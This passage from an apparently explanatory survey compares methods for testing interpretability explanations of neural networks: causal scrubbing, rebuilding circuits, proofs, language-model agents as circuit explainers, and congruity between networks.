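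A successful prediction counts for more if people couldn't have made it without the explanation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, used an automated pipeline to find unexpected behaviour in language models and explain it by editing the prompts. They then asked AI agents to predict the effects of these edits. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that just read the transcript. An agent's correct predictions are therefore weak evidence for the tools, although the tools may still have given accurate readings, since the transcript may have contained everything the agents needed. The explanation of the bracket circuit does better by this standard, because someone who had only seen the model close lists correctly would have had no particular reason to expect its errors to vary with the density of brackets.

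### Causal scrubbing

Checking a prediction about outputs tests an explanation at only a few points. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 paper from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, proposed a way to test the whole explanation at once. The researcher draws the explanation as a graph and matches its nodes to parts of the network. If two inputs give a node the same value, the explanation implies that the matching activations are interchangeable. The algorithm makes every such swap and measures how much performance the network loses.

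Redwood's example is a network that takes three numbers and outputs whether the first or the second is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D combines the results. The hypothesis also says that part C and the third number don't affect the output.

Suppose the input is (5, 6, 7), for which the answer is yes. The algorithm works backwards from the output:

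1. It picks another input for which D should be "yes", such as (2, 9, 1).
2. On that input A should be "no" and B "yes". The algorithm therefore computes A from a third input whose first number is at most 3, and B from a fourth input whose second number is above 3.
3. It computes C from a random input, and also randomises the numbers that A and B supposedly ignore.

The final answer should still be yes, although almost nothing in the network now comes from (5, 6, 7). If A actually depends on the third number, the scrambling will damage the output. Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave performance unchanged, so unlike the tests behind IIA, it never checks whether changing a variable changes the answer in the right way.

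#### The parenthesis checker

Redwood tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced, as "(())" is and "())(" isn't. The team's explanation starts with three attention heads. Two of them check that the string begins with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds. The third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The score is

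performance recovered = 1 − (scrubbed loss − normal loss) / (random loss − normal loss)

The normal loss was 0.0003, and randomly shuffling the right answers raised it to 4.30. When the team assigned these roles to the three heads without specifying how the heads get their information, the scrubbed loss was 0.30, so the explanation recovered 93%. The score fell to 88% when they added where the first two heads get their information, to 84% when they specified the third head's sources instead, and to 72% when they specified both.

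The scores fall because a more specific explanation allows more swaps. The most specific version combined activations from up to 51 inputs in one run. A vague explanation can therefore score higher than a detailed one that is mostly right, so it makes sense to compare scores only between about equally specific explanations.

An earlier version left out the check that the string begins with an open parenthesis, and it still recovered 88%. The team couldn't tell from that score what was missing. They found the gap by looking at which strings the heads treated as unbalanced.

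The 72% figure is also hard to interpret. It corresponds to a loss of 1.22. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so a program that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of only 0.57. The explanation looks worthless by that comparison, even though the scrubbed network still classified 82% of the strings correctly, compared with 61% for shuffled answers. The loss is high largely because the network is very confident, so each mistake adds a lot to it.

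Redwood also tested an explanation of induction heads, which continue repeated text, in a two-layer language model. The widely accepted explanation was too simple and recovered only 35% of performance on text where induction is likely to help. The team raised this to 86% by revising the explanation to let the heads match three tokens in a row instead of one, let more information from the first layer reach them, and treat three earlier heads as a special case.

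#### Is the test too strict?

One early reader worried that the proposal demands too much of a circuit, and the replication of the sparse-transformer work also calls causal scrubbing "possibly too strict". Part of this strictness is hard to defend, because the algorithm swaps activations only between inputs that give a node exactly the same value, so it can't test whether a component approximately tracks a continuous quantity. Redwood also accepts explanations that recover less than 100%, and admits that this fits badly with its strict swapping rule.

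Gao and colleagues still think that full confidence in their circuits will require some variant of the method. That requirement seems reasonable for an explanation that is claimed to be complete. If the claim is only to have found the main route, a low score may just reflect smaller routes that the explanation omits.

#### Errors the test misses

A false explanation can also get a perfect score. *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* demonstrates this with small programs whose workings are known. In one, a program has to add up a list whose last number is either 1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. Its average error is 2. Someone wrongly proposes that the program ignores the last number, so the algorithm replaces that number with a random 1 or −1:

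- Half the time the number stays the same, and the error is still 2.
- A quarter of the time −1 replaces 1, and the error falls to 0.
- A quarter of the time 1 replaces −1, and the error rises to 4.

The average is still 2, so the false explanation recovers 100%. Comparing the errors input by input would reveal the problem, because half of them change. Letting an adversary choose the most harmful of the permitted swaps would also reveal it, much as adversarial ablation reveals nodes outside a circuit that cancel each other out. But comparing every input penalizes an explanation for failing to reproduce random noise, which may have nothing to do with why the model works.

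The test also can't show which of two properties a component detects if they always occur together in the data, because the same swaps are then allowed for both. Nor does it check the computation inside a node. For positive numbers, "x is greater than y" and "1/x is less than 1/y" are always true together, so a one-node explanation that uses either will pass. To test whether a network sorts a list by one method or another, a researcher has to write the method's steps as separate nodes. The test works well when the steps are written out this way. For a program that adds four digits from left to right, it gave perfect scores to the correct order and to the one that only exchanges the first two digits, and worse scores to orders that were further off.

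#### What became of it

Other researchers have used causal scrubbing mostly on small models. One researcher reports that the explanation of modular addition held up quite well in his version of the test. Causal scrubbing also inspired ACDC. But causal scrubbing is awkward to implement, and its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop it, adds that people have little incentive to use a test that makes their explanations look bad.

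Shlegeris regards the low scores as the main result. His team gave up interpretability within months, partly because of them, and he doubts that anyone will produce very faithful explanations of models beyond toy size. He would rather judge techniques by whether they help with practical tasks. That is a sensible test of a technique, but it doesn't replace a test of the explanation, because a tool can be useful for reasons unrelated to whether its explanation is true.

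### Rebuilding the computation

If a description is detailed enough, someone should be able to build a working copy from it. Cammarata and colleagues did this for the curve-detecting neurons of InceptionV1 in *Curve Circuits* (2021). Without looking at the original weights, one of them wrote a small program that set the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers of a new network. When the team showed drawn curves to both networks, the new neurons responded much like the original ones across a range of curvatures and angles.

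Rebuilding helps expose gaps in an explanation, because a vague phrase such as "combines lines into curves" doesn't determine any weights. The copy performed worse than the original on colours and textures, which suggests the description had left something out. But a working copy shows only that the described method is enough to produce the behaviour. A clock network built to explain a pizza network would give the right sums by steps the pizza network doesn't use. This objection is weaker for the curve detectors, because the team had derived the algorithm from the original's weights.

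A researcher can make the test harder by putting the rebuilt part into the original network, where later layers must be able to use its output. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) does this with attention heads. It collects a head's attention patterns on a range of inputs, searches for a short program that reproduces them, and runs the model with the program in place of the head. It reports that programs can replace a substantial fraction of heads without changing the model's behaviour much. The program describes where a head attends, so someone still has to explain what the head copies from there.

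*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) aims to rewrite a whole transformer as a program in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to a transformer's. The method first translates a small GPT-2-style model into a program with exactly the same outputs, which is possible if layer normalisation is treated as linear. This program explains little more than a copy of the network would, so the method then uses interventions to remove whatever the behaviour doesn't need and replaces learned parts with simple operations. For models trained on algorithmic tasks and formal languages, the final program is often short and readable.

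If the program recovered from a model is short, researchers can also test it by running the model on inputs longer than those it was trained on. One conjecture is that a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones if the task has a short RASP program. If the model failed on the longer inputs, that would be evidence against either the recovered program or the conjecture.

### Proving a guarantee

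All of these tests use a sample of inputs, whereas a proof can cover every input. The 2024 study by Gross and colleagues that ARC drew on used proofs to grade explanations of transformers that had to output the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, checking every input would take 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) runs.

An explanation can shorten the proof. Suppose that an attention head attends most to the largest number and copies what it attends to. With made-up figures, suppose also that each number gets at least e² ≈ 7.4 times as much weight as the number just below it. Even if the other three numbers are all only one smaller, the largest gets at least

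7.4 / (7.4 + 3) ≈ 71%

of the attention. If nothing else in the network can overturn a lead of 71% to 29%, the model is right on every input. To show this, a researcher has to check the weights for 64 numbers and how the head copies each one, instead of 16.8 million runs. If the head in fact attended to the smallest number, this proof would fail.

A better explanation should therefore give a shorter proof, a higher guaranteed accuracy, or both. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that among these shorter proofs, a more faithful understanding gave better guarantees. Measuring length as well as accuracy also deals with the case where a network is offered as its own explanation, because a proof that simply runs the network is the longest useful proof.

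However, a poor guarantee doesn't refute an explanation. Suppose the explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which can move the result by 0.01 in either direction. If the effects are unrelated, they typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for the worst case of 1. Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of such unstructured errors as a main obstacle. It is also one reason ARC turned from proofs to heuristic explanations, which give up the guarantee.

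### Language models as explainers

Most of these tests need a definite hypothesis for every component, and these hypotheses take people a long time to write. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents write them. They needed circuits with known answers, so they used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow RASP programs, with 163 components in total. In one circuit, which computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", an MLP marks each "x" and an attention head averages the marks, much as in the bracket circuit.

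The agent HyVE receives a circuit and example inputs and outputs. For each component, it examines activations and attention patterns, proposes a role, and writes and runs an experiment to test it. If the result contradicts the proposal, the agent tries again. It then gives each component a written description and one of five tags, such as "indicator" or "aggregator", and describes the task the whole circuit performs. Two language models grade the written answers, and the lower grade counts. These grades agreed well with human judges' grades on a sample of 10 tasks.

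| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components are "mappers" and an agent that always answered "mapper" would score 44%. Qwen got two-thirds of the tags right but few of the descriptions. The circuits are also small, averaging about two components each, compared with 26 heads for the indirect object task.

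The stronger models usually based their first guesses on what they had observed. They more often went wrong later, when they planned tests incompletely, wrote code that failed, or left guesses unresolved. The agents were therefore least reliable at trying to refute their own hypotheses, which is the part of the work that needs the most care.

Khan and colleagues also ran the test on an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B, using a published circuit for adding three numbers. Claude described 8 of the circuit's 10 components correctly, while GPT-5.4 got 6 right and 3 partly right. These results are encouraging, but in this test the descriptions were graded against another team's interpretation of the circuit.

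#### Grading against published explanations

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Tal Haklay and colleagues looked at what can go wrong with such answer keys. They built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and tested it on six circuits from earlier research, including the indirect object and Greater-Than circuits. The agent ran an average of about 4.5 rounds of experiments per component. GPT-5 then tried to match the agent's descriptions to the published ones.

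The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than a single request to Claude with a fixed set of results. The comparison does not measure how the agent reached its answers. The agent often tested its ideas on new kinds of prompts, for example to see whether a head that finds the recipient of a gift also works when nobody gives anything.

Some of the published answers were doubtful. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support the label "previous-token head" for one head in Pythia-160M. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that noticed this would lose marks for disagreeing with the published answer.

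Like GPT-5, Claude had already learned the indirect object circuit, and it could list the circuit's heads by layer and number without running any experiments. During the tests it never mentioned recognising the task and mostly avoided the original paper's terms. For another circuit, it could guess an algorithm close to the published one.

To find out how much the agent relied on memory, the team mixed the agent's experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy hardly changed until more than 70% of the results were scrambled, then fell substantially, so it wasn't simply reciting the paper. Accuracy may have held up until then because memory filled in the gaps, or because the agent could still read the results despite the noise. Khan and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out the two indirect object tasks in their collection.

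#### Scores without an answer key

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that doesn't need published answers. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model. They exchange the weights that determine where the heads attend, then separately those that determine what they write, and average the two changes in the model's predictions. This gives a distance between each pair of heads. A head's score is

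(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the other heads in its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.4, the score is 0.5. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own.

For the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, the published groups averaged 0.21, the agent's groups 0.03, and random groups −0.28. On a task about tracking objects in boxes, the published groups averaged 0.17 and the agent's groups −0.13. A researcher can use the test to identify bad groupings and choose between runs, but it doesn't check the descriptions, so an agent could put all the name movers together and still be wrong about what they do.

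Checking predictions on fresh text, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did with their rules for single weights, tests the description itself.

### Comparing two networks

Sun and Toneva ask whether two networks share an explanation, a question that doesn't require a written explanation. If the networks do, someone who has explained a small network could apply the same explanation to a larger one. Under their principle, two interpretations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

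Nobody can list every such network, so they generate variants by changing components outside a network's circuit, which shouldn't affect its interpretation. They then measure how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's. In each round they ask, for each of the two networks, whether one of its own variants is at least as close to it as the other network is. If the answer is yes s times in n rounds, then

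congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Ten rounds give 20 comparisons. If the networks share an interpretation, a network's own variant should have no advantage, so s should be about 10 and the congruity about 1. If it always wins, s is 20 and the congruity is 0.

To check the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its entries. They made 100 transformers for each algorithm. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm and averaged 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. It averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms, so the score also reflects partial similarity. A graded score seems right for cases like the clock and the pizza, which count as the same algorithm or different ones depending on how much detail one cares about.

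They next compared language models on the indirect object task. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models of different sizes use much the same circuit, and that Pythia models share a different one. Congruity averaged 0.73 among the GPT-2 models and 0.92 among the Pythia models, but 0.13 between the two families. There were unexplained exceptions, such as a higher-than-usual score between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium.

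The method requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, so a mistake in the circuit search carries over into the comparison. The result also depends on how different the variants are. If the changes barely affect a network's activations, its own variants will nearly always be closer, and two networks with the same algorithm will look different.

Sun and Toneva also used congruity to compare tasks within GPT-2. Predicting a closing bracket or the end of a sentence was more similar to identifying parts of speech than predicting tokens in general was. This fits the idea that these tokens depend mainly on grammar. But the score for tokens in general was already 0.48, slightly higher than the average between different sorting algorithms, so a middling score can't establish that two processes share an explanation.
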